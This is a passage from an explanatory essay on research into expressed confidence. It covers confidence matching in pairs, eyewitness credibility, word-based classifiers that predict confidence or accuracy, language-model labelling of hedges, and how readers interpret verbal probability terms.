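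These results are somewhat fragile. Each condition had only ten usable questions, so the accuracy scores were not very reliable. The students also always saw percentages before they talked. No condition gave them a partner's answer without the partner's confidence, so the experiment can't establish how much of the gain came from confidence.

### When the surer partner is wrong

All of this assumes that more confident people are more often right. Asher Koriat studied questions on which most people choose the same wrong answer and are more confident than those who choose the right one. Blanchard and colleagues describe his finding that pairs still rely on confidence when answering such questions, so they do worse together than alone.

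An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose 60% of people get a question wrong. Two people picked at random will both be wrong 36% of the time and will disagree 48% of the time. If the wrong partner is surer in two thirds of the disagreements, following the surer partner adds another 32%, so the pair is wrong 68% of the time. Likewise, if 60% of people are right and the right partner is surer in two thirds of the disagreements, the pair is right 68% of the time. Whether following the surer partner helps or hurts therefore depends on how confidence relates to accuracy on that question.

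Koriat's explanation is that confidence reflects how likely a person is to give the same answer again, not directly whether the answer is correct. People who hold a common misconception tend to repeat it, so they feel certain of it. Partners who share the misconception won't discover the error by comparing answers, because they will agree.

### Advisers who turn out to be wrong

In adviser experiments, one person gives advice and another, usually called the judge, makes the decision. Friedemann and colleagues cite studies from 1996 and 2002 in which an adviser's confidence was the best predictor of the adviser's influence. This fits the confidence heuristic, but such a correlation can also arise because more confident advisers give better advice.

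In *Speaker trustworthiness*, Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) isolated the effect of confidence by having two witnesses make the same claim. They adapted a 2008 experiment by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues and ran it online with 217 people. Each participant read two statements about a car accident. The witnesses disagreed about which car was at fault, but both identified the same man as a passenger. One witness was sure of everything, while the other was sure of everything except the passenger. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 and chose which statement they believed. They did this three times, as they learned more.

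In one group, both witnesses turned out to be wrong about the passenger but had a good excuse. In the other, both were right only by luck.

| What participants had learned | Credibility of confident witness | Credibility of unsure witness | Believed the confident witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1:** nothing yet | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| Both identified the wrong man | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| The passenger had an identical twin | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
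| **Group 2:** nothing yet | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| Both identified the right man | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
| Neither could have seen his face | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

The confident witness had an advantage until participants could check his claim. When it proved wrong, he lost 1.7 points, while the unsure witness, who had made the same mistake, lost none. The witnesses disagreed only about who had caused the accident. The confident witness's mistake was about a passenger, but it still reduced the number of people who believed his account by about two thirds.

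The last row in each group suggests that people care about whether the confidence was justified as well as whether the claim was true. When an identical twin explained the confident witness's mistake, the witness's credibility recovered to slightly below its starting level. In Tenney's original experiment, it had recovered fully. When security camera footage showed that neither witness could have seen the passenger's face, the confident witness lost credibility even though he was right.

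Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (2017), treat confidence as a commitment by which the speaker loses something if the message proves unreliable. A similar penalty can discourage people from saying "definitely" when they are unsure. According to Pozzi and Mazzarella's summary of the results, people penalized a wrong speaker more when they had trusted him for his confidence than when they had trusted him for another reason, such as his record.

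The witness experiment is fairly direct evidence for such a penalty, and it used written text. It also suggests that Omar would benefit from giving his reasons. If he writes "definitely 200, because we ran out at 180 last year", Dana can still trust him after a storm keeps half the guests away. But the participants had nothing at stake, and they rated the credibility of fictional witnesses, not how much weight to give someone's advice. The penalty also appeared only after someone had checked the facts. Before that, nearly two thirds of participants believed the more confident witness.

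### Public and private confidence

People can express more or less confidence than they feel. *Private–public mappings in human prefrontal cortex* gives the example of an employee who is certain that his manager is wrong but disagrees tentatively to avoid friction. Confidence matching could likewise change only people's words or ratings, or it could change how sure they feel.

Friedemann and colleagues ran two experiments, with 29 and 59 participants, to separate these possibilities. Participants judged, for instance, which of two boxes contained more dots, and worked with two simulated partners they believed were real people. Both partners were right about 80% of the time, but one averaged 67% confidence and the other 92%. In one session, participants got no feedback and earned more for accurate answers and honest confidence ratings, under a scoring rule like the quadratic one. In the other,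 they learned the correct answer each time, and the answer given with more confidence counted for both the participant and the partner.

In both sessions, people rated their confidence between 4.5 and 7.5 points higher when they worked with the more confident partner. This effect was about as large as the difference between their ratings for right and wrong answers, which was around 5 points.

To measure private confidence, the researchers sometimes offered a second look at an easier version of the picture, reasoning that people who already felt sure would decline. In the session without feedback, people who reported the same confidence were about equally likely to decline with either partner, so their ratings seemed to reflect how sure they felt. In the session where the surer answer won, people who reported the same confidence declined more often with the unconfident partner. They apparently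 felt surer than they claimed and had lowered their ratings to suit the partner. This evidence is only suggestive, because within each session the partner's effect on the total number of second looks was small enough to be due to chance.

*Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* suggests that a partner's confidence can change how sure people actually feel, even when they get feedback and the surer answer wins. In two experiments with 12 and 15 people, participants who worked with a confident simulated partner became surer and faster, but not more accurate. Their pupils were also smaller between trials, which the researchers took as a sign of less uncertainty. Pupil size also varies with effort and arousal, so this finding doesn't settle the disagreement with Friedemann's results.

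The effect can also outlast the partnership. In a *Current Biology* paper, Andreassen, Frith and Yon conclude that changes in how people express confidence to others can change their private confidence when they are alone. Birkbeck's *Confidence is contagious, scientists find* describes experiments in which more than 200 people made difficult visual judgements with a simulated partner who was always confident or always unsure. When they worked alone again, those who'd had the confident partner stayed more confident, and those who'd had the unsure one stayed less confident. On that description, the researchers varied the partner's confidence, not the participants' own statements, so the partner's example may have changed how people felt directly. It's also unclear how long the change lasts.

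If confidence spreads in this way, Dana may feel sure of a number partly because Omar always sounds sure. In that case, her agreement with him should count for less than a stranger's.

### From faint patches to work decisions

Laboratory tasks are good for establishing causes. When researchers invent a partner and vary only the partner's confidence, any difference in participants' ratings must come from that change. Researchers also know the correct answer, which is rare in office disagreements.

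The same simplicity limits how far the results carry over. People can say little about why a patch looked darker, so they can share little besides their confidence, whereas Omar can produce last year's invoice. Bang and colleagues note that people tend to be underconfident about what they perceive but overconfident about what they know, so following the more confident partner may be riskier for questions of fact than for judgments about faint patches. The partners in the visual experiments also had no reason to compete for influence or protect a reputation at work. Several of the groups were made up entirely of young male friends.

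Most of these pairs also talked aloud or exchanged ratings. When someone in the two-display task said "I think I saw something", the partner heard the tone and hesitation as well as the words, while the researchers who coded the transcripts had only the text.

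## Predicting confidence and correctness from people's words

Researchers who have only a transcript are in much the same position as Dana reading a chat, but they can use a computer to compare thousands of transcripts. If people who feel sure choose different words from people who don't, a program may be able to learn the difference from examples. Researchers train such a program, called a language classifier, to predict a label, such as "confident" or "correct", from the words of a text.

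### How a program learns from word counts

The simplest classifiers ignore grammar and word order and only count words, a method researchers call a "bag of words". Suppose a company has 200 old chats, 100 by writers who privately noted beforehand that they felt sure and 100 by writers who noted that they didn't. The word "guess" appears in 10 of the sure writers' chats and 30 of the unsure writers' chats, while "there" appears in 40 and 20. These counts give likelihood ratios of 1/3 for "guess" and 2 for "there", like the ones Dana needed for "pretty sure". If a new chat contains both words, and sure and unsure writers are equally common, the odds that its writer felt sure are 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, which is a probability of 40%.

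Multiplying the ratios treats every word as separate evidence, but "pretty" and "sure" often turn up together, so this method would count one phrase twice. Logistic regression avoids the problem by choosing the weights of all the words together:

score = b + w₁ × (count of word 1) + w₂ × (count of word 2) + …

probability that the writer felt sure = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The computer starts with arbitrary weights and calculates the probability that the writer is sure for every chat in the training set. It then keeps adjusting the weights and the constant b to make the true labels more probable, until further changes don't help. A word with a positive weight raises the probability that the writer is sure, and one with a negative weight lowers it.

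A classifier with hundreds of adjustable weights can learn coincidences as well as real patterns. If three confident writers in the training texts happened to mention the weather, it may give "rain" a positive weight, as if the word signaled confidence. Researchers therefore test the classifier on texts it wasn't trained on.

Counting words also ignores their order. "I'm sure it's not today" and "I'm not sure it's today" contain exactly the same words, so a bag-of-words model gives them the same score. Newer classifiers consider each word's context, but it is harder to tell which words they rely on.

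### Who is surer in StreetCrowd

Liye Fu, Lillian Lee and Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil used word counts in *When confidence and competence collide*, their study of StreetCrowd. In this online game, a team tries to work out where Google Street View images were taken. Each player first explores the place alone for up to three minutes, marks a guess on a map and types a short reason for it. The player then rates their confidence by clicking one of four buttons: "Could be anywhere", "I know the continent!", "I know the country!!" or "I know the region!!!". The team then meets in a chat room, where players can talk and move a shared marker but can no longer explore. Because players rate their confidence before the chat, their teammates can't influence the rating.

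The four buttons correspond to four levels of correctness, so a player who claims to know the country but gets only the continent right is overconfident. An earlier version of the game had a slider from 0% to 100%. The researchers dropped it partly because of the mapping problem: they couldn't tell whether one player's 65% meant more confidence than another's 60%. Players who claimed to know more tended to zoom in further on the map before guessing, so they don't seem to have clicked at random. More than half of the players misjudged how precise their guess was.

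In one game, only one player had guessed the right country, France, and that player had claimed to know just the continent. The player said a well-kept mountain road suggested Europe and moved the marker to France. A teammate who had noticed a lot of sheep moved it to New Zealand.

To find out whether confidence gives players influence, Fu and colleagues compared the most and least accurate player in each team. They measured a player's influence as follows:

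influence = (distance from the other player's guess to the team's guess) / (the sum of both players' distances to the team's guess)

If the team settles on a point 200 km from Dana's guess and 600 km from Omar's, Dana's influence is 600/800, or 0.75. Like advice weight, influence measures whose answer prevailed, not whether it was right. Among players at the same level of correctness, the more confident one tended to have more influence, though the relationship was modest, with a rank correlation of 0.21 between the difference in confidence and influence.

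In 227 teams, the least accurate player was surer than the most accurate one. Of these teams, 37% ended up further from the true location than their members had been on average, compared with 26% of the other teams. The researchers didn't assign anyone's confidence, so the teams may have differed in other ways too. Still, among teams with the same gap in correctness, the surer the better player was relative to the worse one, the more the team improved on its members' guesses.

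The confidence heuristic would explain this as teammates noticing who is surer and deferring to that person. The chats offer some support for a different explanation, that surer players may have had more influence because they made more suggestions, and not because their tone made each suggestion more convincing. Surer players brought more ideas into the discussion, such as "alps" or "arid", and moved the marker more often, even when they were no more accurate than their teammates. They didn't type noticeably more words. The researchers also found no significant link between a player's confidence and the share of that player's ideas that teammates took up.

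### What the words gave away

The researchers then tested whether a program could identify the more confident player from the chat. They paired the most and least confident players in each team and kept only the pairs whose guesses were equally correct, which left 747 pairs from 216 puzzles. A program using only the players' accuracy would be right about half the time, so any result above 50% had to come from some other difference between the players.

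For each pair, the classifier used the difference between the two players' word counts. The researchers removed nouns, adjectives and other words about geography, which left 474 words that might be informative in other settings. They also tested it on one puzzle at a time after training it on all the others, so it couldn't benefit from clues that applied to only one place.

A classifier based on word choice identified the more confident player 58% of the time. A second classifier, which used only counts of the ideas a player introduced in the typed reason, in the first three messages and in the whole game, was right 60% of the time. The two early counts had about twice the weight of the overall count, which suggests that the start of a conversation is especially informative. The total number of words did no better than guessing. With 747 pairs, chance could easily shift these percentages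 by a couple of points, so the difference between 58% and 60% means little.

Some of the most informative words were not the obvious ones:

| Kind of word | Pointed to the surer player | Pointed to the less sure player |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges and similar verbs | probably, maybe, might, should, can | guess, could |
| Certainty markers | 100%, actually, pretty (sure) | |
| Question words | which | how, what, where, why |
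| Pronouns | we | me, you |
| Verbs of thinking | think | thought, thinking |
| Agreement and fillers | | too, sounds (good), ah, haha |

Although "might" and "probably" are hedges, they predicted which player was more confident. Fu and colleagues suggest that confident people may use some hedges to persuade their partners gently, and people also hedge to be polite. Another possible reason is that people need a claim before they can hedge it. Someone who types "it might be too far north" is testing a theory, while someone with no theory is more likely to type "what do you think?" or "no clue haha". When the researchers gave the program a list of hedges and a list of phrases that express agreement, its accuracy barely changed.

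A 58% success rate is good evidence that confidence affects wording, but the program's pick is very weak evidence about any one person. In 100 pairs, the program would pick the surer player about 58 times, only eight more than expected from guessing. If it picks Omar over Dana, the odds that he is surer are about 1.4 to 1. Judging one player without a teammate for comparison would be harder still. If the scores of surer and less sure players follow bell curves of equal width, 58% on pairs corresponds to about 56% on individuals.

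Combining a classifier's weak judgments across many chats can make the overall result more accurate. Suppose Omar is more confident than Dana in each of 25 chats, and the classifier identifies the more confident person with 58% accuracy in each chat. If its errors are independent, it will pick Omar in a majority of the chats about 79% of the time. Such a classifier is therefore more useful for studying habits or large groups than for deciding whom to believe in a single chat.

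Even perfect predictions wouldn't have helped these pairs choose the better guess, because the researchers had selected players who were equally correct. The 58% result is from 2017 and was based on counts of 474 words. A current language model can follow an argument through a whole chat, so it might do considerably better.

### What eyewitnesses' words add to their numbers

Researchers can use experiments on eyewitness memory to predict accuracy as well as confidence. In a typical experiment, participants watch a video of a staged crime and then try to pick the culprit from a lineup of photographs. They describe in their own words how sure they are, and many also give a number. The researchers know who the culprit is, so they can check every answer. Police usually ask real witnesses to express their confidence in words rather than numbers.

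In *The language of accurate and inaccurate eyewitnesses*, Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and Dodson (2022) trained classifiers to predict from witnesses' statements whether they had picked the right person. The witnesses' words improved the predictions even when their numeric ratings and response times were already available. The words were more informative when they came from people who are good at recognising faces. Similarly, when Dana's colleagues A and B used the same phrase, it deserved more weight from the one who used it more selectively.

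One possible explanation is that a number is too coarse to express everything a witness knows about their own confidence. In *A comparison between numeric confidence ratings and verbal confidence statements*, Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and colleagues (2024) compared rating scales with 3, 6, 21 and 101 points. Finer scales separated right identifications from wrong ones better, but verbal statements still contained information that the ratings missed. The researchers recommend collecting both.

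The extra information may not be about confidence. Greenspan, Lyman and Heaton (2024) point out in *Assessing Verbal Eyewitness Confidence Statements Using Natural Language Processing* that the statements in the 2022 study included reasons as well as expressions of confidence. If two witnesses both choose 80% and one adds a detail about the man's eyebrows, that detail may give the classifier its advantage.

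### Sorting witnesses into three levels of confidence

Greenspan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict how sure witnesses felt. They started with RoBERTa, a language model that had learned general patterns of English by guessing hidden words in a large body of text. They trained it further on witnesses' statements, using each witness's own confidence rating as the label. Ratings up to 25% counted as low confidence, 26% to 74% as medium, and 75% or above as high. Because RoBERTa processes words in context, it can learn that "very sure" and "not very sure" belong at opposite ends of the scale.

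The researchers tested the classifier on 4,541 witnesses from four other experiments. It chose the right confidence level for 71% of them overall, and for between 66% and 73% in each experiment. When it only had to distinguish high confidence from everything else, it was right 83% of the time. These scores are far above StreetCrowd's 58%, but the witnesses were answering a direct question about how confident they were, while the StreetCrowd players were debating clues such as roads and sheep.

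The mapping problem rules out a perfect score. If "pretty confident" means 80% to one witness and 60% to another, a program given only those two words must get at least one of them wrong. Greenspan and colleagues calculated the highest possible score for each experiment by looking for such conflicts. In the largest experiment, with 2,499 witnesses, the highest possible score was 85%, and the classifier scored 73%. In one with only 118 witnesses, the limit was 97.5%, but in such a small group few people will have used exactly the same words, so conflicts had little chance to appear.

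RoBERTa is an old model, so the 71% is best read as what was possible at the time. A newer model might come closer to the limit, but it couldn't exceed it without information from outside the statement, such as how the same witness usually talks.

The classifier's three levels predicted who had picked the right person about as well as the witnesses' numerical confidence ratings did. In two of the experiments, highly confident witnesses were right only about 13 percentage points more often than the rest. In the other two, accuracy rose steeply with confidence, reaching about 85% among the most confident witnesses. Sorting witnesses by their words reproduced both patterns. In the two larger experiments, however, the numerical ratings added some information that the classifier's levels lacked.

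The analysis included only witnesses who picked someone from a lineup that contained the culprit, so it doesn't establish how well the classifier would do with witnesses who picked someone from a lineup that didn't. This limitation is important because police don't know whether their suspect is the culprit, and the most damaging mistake is to pick an innocent suspect from a lineup without the culprit.

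### Measuring vagueness

Greenspan's classifier doesn't simply choose a level. It gives each statement a probability of being low, medium or high, and the researchers used these probabilities to measure how vague the statement was. They call the measure confidence entropy:

confidence entropy = −[p(low) × log₂ p(low) + p(medium) × log₂ p(medium) + p(high) × log₂ p(high)]

A term in the entropy sum counts as 0 if its probability is 0. The entropy is 0 if the classifier is certain of one level, 1 if it gives two levels 50% each, and about 1.58, the maximum, if all three levels are equally likely. When one witness claimed to be "completely, 100% confident", the classifier gave the statement a 99% chance of expressing high confidence, for an entropy of about 0.1. Another witness recognised nobody but thought it "absolutely possible" that the man was there. The classifier gave that statement 20%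 for high, 42% for medium and 37% for low, for an entropy of 1.52.

Vagueness differs from low confidence. "I have no idea" clearly expresses low confidence, but a witness who is very sure could also say "I believe I saw this one", which leaves the reader unsure how confident they are. In the two experiments where confidence predicted accuracy well, highly confident witnesses who expressed themselves vaguely were right less often than those who were clear.

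The effect was small, however. When the researchers fully accounted for the witnesses' numeric ratings, entropy still helped to predict accuracy in one experiment, though only just (p = 0.049), and it didn't help in the other (p = 0.52). Entropy may also measure something other than vagueness. It is high when the classifier can't clearly classify a statement, which can happen because the wording is unusual, even if any human reader would understand it. One witness replied "that's a clown question, bro", which is hard to classify for reasons that have little to do with memory.

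### When feedback changes the words

Feedback from police can weaken the link between a witness's words and the accuracy of their identification. If an officer tells a hesitant witness that they picked the suspect, the witness may feel and sound surer without remembering anything more. *Understanding Verbal Confidence Statements* (Grabman, 2022), a dissertation on witness statements, compared classifiers with human evaluators. The classifiers judged which identifications were correct about as well as people did, or better, but they tended to overestimate accuracy when witnesses had received feedback.

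A classifier trained on witnesses who received no feedback can overestimate the accuracy of witnesses who did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all identifications are right, and that witnesses without feedback say "I'm certain" after 60% of right identifications and 20% of wrong ones. A witness who says this has a 75% chance of being right. Now suppose officers give every witness encouraging feedback, and witnesses say it after 80% of right identifications and 60% of wrong ones. The chance of being right falls to 57%, but the classifier will still estimate it at 75%.

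The witnesses in this example may honestly feel certain, in which case a classifier that infers certainty from their words would be correct about their feelings. It would be wrong only if someone took its output as an estimate of accuracy. The same mistake could happen in an office if Dana told Omar that 200 sounded right and then took Omar's growing confidence as further evidence for 200.

### Reasons as evidence of a real memory

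In *Memory justifications provide valid indicators of retrieval accuracy across time* (2025), Gamoran, Groman and colleagues asked people directly for the reasons behind their memories. Their 421 participants studied lists of 16 words and tried to recall one list after 90 seconds and another after a day. For each word they recalled, they typed why they thought it had been on the list and then rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

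Some participants gave a specific reason for remembering a word, such as making up a story about a pearl necklace to remember "pearls". Others wrote that they just remembered it. When participants gave a specific reason, 94% of the recalled words had been on the list, compared with 82% when they didn't. Accuracy for words with a specific reason fell from 99% after the short delay to 82% after a day. It fell by a similar amount for the other words, so having a reason remained about as informative as before.

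The researchers then trained a bag-of-words classifier to predict from the typed explanations whether each recalled word was correct. It separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than the participants' own ratings did, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.80. Some of this success may come from the delay rather than the individual memory. People made far more mistakes after a day, so a word like "yesterday" could help the classifier even if it was otherwise uninformative about the memory. But the participants' ratings also fell after a day, which gave the ratings a similar advantage.

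The classifier's success didn't depend on people saying how sure they were. What they remembered about studying a word seems to have been more revealing than how firmly they said they remembered it. Tentative words, such as "if" and "something", correlated only weakly with the confidence ratings (−0.16). Certainty markers had almost no correlation with the ratings (−0.03) and were rare, making up less than half a percent of the text.

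This gives Dana a reason to ask Omar why he thinks it's 200. But the participants were answering questions about their own memories and had no reason to invent an explanation. A fluent explanation may be a weaker sign that a forecast is right.

### Can a program help people judge witnesses?

People don't always give reasons the weight they deserve. They tend to think a highly confident witness is less likely to be right if the witness says "I remember his eyes" rather than "I remember him". Psychologists call this the featural justification effect. In *Does Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistance Mitigate Biased Evaluations of Eyewitness Identifications?*, Kelso, Grabman and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI's estimate would correct it.

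Each of the 1,010 participants judged a series of witnesses' identifications. One group had no help, and the others received an AI's estimate of how likely each identification was to be correct, presented alone, with a graphical explanation, or in a format meant to make participants think harder before accepting it. The group without help showed the usual bias against witnesses who mentioned a feature. The AI's estimate eliminated this bias, but only among participants who rated the AI as very useful. Participants also resisted the AI's advice more when a witness had mentioned a feature, which is when they most needed correction.

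The experiment measured how useful participants found the AI but didn't manipulate those views. Participants who already agreed with the AI may have rated it as more useful, so persuading sceptics that it is useful wouldn't necessarily remove their bias. The AI's estimates also stayed between 63% and 86%, so participants never saw it express strong doubt about a witness. Participants judged only correct identifications, so the experiment couldn't test whether the AI helps people tell correct identifications from incorrect ones.

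The same research group went on to study that question. *Can AI-Assistance Improve Evaluations of Eyewitness Lineup Identifications?*, a master's thesis by Kelso (2024), reports a second experiment with both correct and incorrect identifications. People could tell them apart to some extent without help, though only somewhat better than chance, as Kelso describes it according to The Bucknellian, a student newspaper. AI assistance improved their judgements when witnesses had mentioned a feature or said that they recognised the person, but made no clear difference when witnesses had said only that the person was familiar. The group's article in the journal PNAS states its overall conclusion in its title, *AI assistance improves people's ability to distinguish correct from incorrect eyewitness lineup identifications* (Kelso, Dobolyi and colleagues, 2025).

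The AI may help mainly where people misread useful evidence, which would explain the difference between types of statement. Someone who says that a face is familiar may give both the program and the human reader very little to work with.

### Labelling hedges now

The oldest way to find hedges in a large body of text is to use a word list. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) uses one list of 65 certainty expressions and another of 70 hedges to score messages written by language models. Such lists are easy to check and always give the same result, but they ignore context. For example, "must" is on the certainty list, but someone who types "it must be tomorrow" is often inferring the answer because they don't know it.

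Many researchers now ask a large language model to label each message instead. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* applies this method to 11.5 hours of talk between 18 pairs of people playing the puzzle game Portal 2. Four people first labelled 176 utterances by hand, using written definitions and examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o then labelled all 24,500 utterances from the transcripts and marked more than 40% as hedged.

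The human annotators often disagreed about uncertainty. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.39, the lowest of the five kinds of label. Kappa is 0 when annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If two annotators each marked 40% of utterances as hedged, they would agree on 52% by chance, and a kappa of 0.39 would mean that they agreed on about 71%. GPT-4o's average agreement with the human annotators was lower, at 0.30, or about 66% in the same example.

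Kappa for uncertainty was 0.39 with or without the recordings, so hearing the players' voices and watching the game didn't improve agreement. Models much stronger than GPT-4o are now available, and they might follow the definitions better. But if careful people with the same instructions disagree this often, there may be no single right label for a model to find. Many of the players' remarks are hard to label. For example, the written guidelines list "You might want to put your blue portal a little higher" as an instruction, and "might" is probably weak evidence there that the speaker has doubts.

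Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, used a language model on a larger scale. They collected 54,827 verdicts on 135 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They had the model label the comment accompanying each verdict as certain or uncertain, then calculated the percentage of certain comments on each side.

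They then asked 2,159 people to judge two dilemmas each, before and after seeing either a summary of the forum's views or no information about other people's views. A judgement counted as weakened if the person changed their verdict or became less confident. This happened to 5% of judgements when people saw no information, and 11% when they saw how certain each side was. Judgements were less likely to weaken when the side that agreed with the participant was more certain, and more likely to weaken when the opposing side was. When participants could also see how many people were on each side, only the certainty of their own side was clearly related to weakening.

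Participants responded to percentages based on forum users' wording. Chen and colleagues describe the display as showing what share of these users "were certain", but nobody had asked the users how certain they felt. Some may have written bluntly because that is how people write on the forum. Moral dilemmas also have no established correct answers, so the percentages can't show which side was more often right.

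### Felt confidence, accuracy and how a text sounds

A program that "detects confidence" may be predicting how sure the writer felt, whether the writer was right, or how sure the text sounds. What it predicts depends mainly on where its labels came from:

| Work | Source of the labels | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| *When confidence and competence collide* | Each player's rating before the chat | Felt confidence |
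| Greenspan and colleagues | Each witness's own number | Felt confidence |
| Gamoran and colleagues | Whether the recalled word was on the list | Accuracy |
| *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* | Human annotators and GPT-4o | How the text sounds |
| Chen and colleagues | A language model | How the text sounds |

Suppose Omar types "probably 200", feels 90% sure, and is wrong. A program that predicts felt confidence should give the message a high score, one that predicts accuracy should give it a low score, and one that labels wording should mark it as hedged. All three would be correct, but only the accuracy score would help Dana order the right number of lunches.

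Confusing these targets can make a tool look more useful than it is. A company could train a program to imitate people's labels of "confident" messages, find that it matches those labels 95% of the time, and offer it to managers as a way to identify knowledgeable employees. But that agreement would only be evidence that the program judges tone much as the labellers do. The company would need the writers' private ratings of their own confidence to test whether the program detects felt confidence, and would have to check their answers to test whether it predicts accuracy.

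Even labels of how confident a text sounds depend on who assigns them. A trained annotator with a page of definitions may react to "might" differently from a busy colleague, and a language model may differ from both. Dana's order depends on how "probably 200" sounds to her.

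## How readers interpret hedges and certainty words

Psychologists measure how people interpret a phrase like "probably" by asking them what percentage it stands for. Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, pooled 21 articles of this kind from 1967 to 2018 and averaged the percentages given for each of 35 phrases. The averages ran from about 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", with "perhaps" at 50%. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, a review of medical research, gives 70% as the typical reading of "likely" or "probable", 40% for "possible" and 20% for "unlikely".

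Such studies measure what readers infer from wording. The speaker is usually invented or absent, so researchers can't compare readers' interpretations with a real speaker's confidence. If readers take "likely" to mean 70%, it doesn't follow that people who write "likely" feel 70% sure, let alone that they are right 70% of the time.

### How far readers disagree

Individual readers interpret the same phrase very differently, though the averages are fairly orderly. Vogel and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment in which readings of "likely" ranged from 50% to 95%. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people to translate 14 phrases into multiples of 5%. On average, two randomly chosen people gave the same number for a phrase only about 18% of the time. Someone who always gave the most popular answer would have matched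 a randomly chosen person 28% of the time.

Greenspan and Loftus (2024), in *Interpreting eyewitness confidence*, ran a similar test with statements attributed to eyewitnesses, all in the form "I am fairly certain". These are some of the results from 66 readers. The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread around the average.

| Phrase | Average reading | Standard deviation | Readers who put it at 80% or more |
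|---|---|---|---|
| Completely certain | 89% | 16 | 77% |
| Very certain | 81% | 12 | 59% |
| Quite certain | 71% | 15 | 35% |
| Fairly certain | 57% | 19 | 12% |
| Somewhat certain | 55% | 20 | 11% |
| Slightly certain | 44% | 21 | 5% |

If readers' estimates for "fairly certain" follow a bell curve, about a third of them fall below 38% or above 76%. Only 53% of readers took "completely certain" to mean 100%. When readers compared phrases directly, half thought "very certain" conveyed more certainty than "almost totally certain", and 27% thought the reverse.

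Context can also affect how readers interpret a phrase. Readers put "I'm very confident" at 86% when a witness seemed to have chosen the words freely, but put "very confident" at 78% when it was the second-highest option on a five-point scale, perhaps because they noticed that the witness had passed over "extremely confident". Greenspan and Loftus found no such drop for several other phrases and don't have an explanation.

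People who agree on a number may still disagree about what to call it. Pennekamp and Mansour (2025), in *Laypeople's interpretations of 'high confidence'*, found that the public's best estimates of "high confidence" peaked at about 91%, whereas Greenspan and Loftus set the threshold at 80%.

Writers vary in how they express confidence at least as much as readers vary in how they interpret it. In *Variability in verbal eyewitness confidence*, Pennekamp, Mansour and Batstone (2024) collected confidence statements from people who had picked someone from a lineup. The 1,099 identifications produced 781 different responses, which the researchers reduced to 132 distinct statements. About a third of the witnesses gave a number even though they were free to use their own words.

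Dhami and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, report that people have, on average, no more than about ten terms for probability. People tend to use their own terms consistently and to rank them in much the same order as other people do. Dana is therefore safer concluding that Omar's "very likely" is stronger than his "likely" than putting a percentage on either.

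### Adding numbers to the words

Climate scientists have tried to solve the problem by defining the words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90% and "unlikely" for those below 33%. Its reports include a table of these definitions.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a test of whether the public understands the reports' probability words as intended. Budescu's team showed eight sentences from the reports to people in 25 samples, in 17 languages, and received almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the scientists intended. One group had access to the table defining the words, while another saw the range beside each word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The second group's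 estimates fitted the definitions better and varied less between languages.

The official definitions don't match ordinary usage, which is part of the trouble. Budescu's team set new ranges based on how Americans said they used the words, then applied them to Australian and British readers' answers. About 40% of the answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones.

A table elsewhere in the document doesn't help much if nobody opens it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, mention an earlier survey in which readers clicked on the link to the table only one time in eight. They tested four formats on 924 people, using sentences from American intelligence reports and the intelligence agencies' own definitions. Each reader gave a lowest and highest probability for a phrase, and the researchers calculated

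percentage overlap = (width of the overlap) / (width from the lowest to the highest limit) × 100

For instance, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5% to 20%. If a reader answers 1% to 15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

The average overlap was 32% when readers saw only the words and 66% when the correct range was in brackets beside the word. A linked table and a pop-up box did not substantially improve it. Even with the range in the sentence, some readers apparently treated it as a suggestion or answered with their own view of the event.

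Dhami and Mandel describe a "preference paradox" in which most people prefer to express their own uncertainty in words but to receive other people's in numbers. When Greenspan and Loftus asked people to imagine witnessing a robbery, however, 69% said they would rather report their confidence as a number. People may want more precision when talking to the police than in casual conversation.

### When readers add their own beliefs

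Readers also consider how plausible a statement is, based partly on the event's base rate, meaning how common it is in general. They tend to assign "likely" a higher number when it describes a common event than a rare one. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the reader wants to know. If Dana wants to know how many people will come, she should combine Omar's "likely" with what she knows about past attendance, as Bayes' rule recommends. But that knowledge is mostly irrelevant if she wants to know how sure Omar is.

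Grabman and Dodson (2018), in *Prior knowledge influences interpretations of eyewitness confidence statements*, tested whether people keep these two questions separate. They asked 181 people to play a police officer and estimate from a witness's written statement how certain the witness was. Participants knew that the witnesses had never been told whom the police suspected. Yet participants read moderately confident statements as 66% certain when the witness had picked the police's suspect, 56% when participants knew of no suspect, and 49% when the witness had picked someone else.

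The moderate statements were worded slightly differently in the three conditions ("pretty certain", "fairly confident" and "pretty sure"), which may explain some of the gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the bias persisted in a later experiment in which witnesses gave a number, such as "60% certain".

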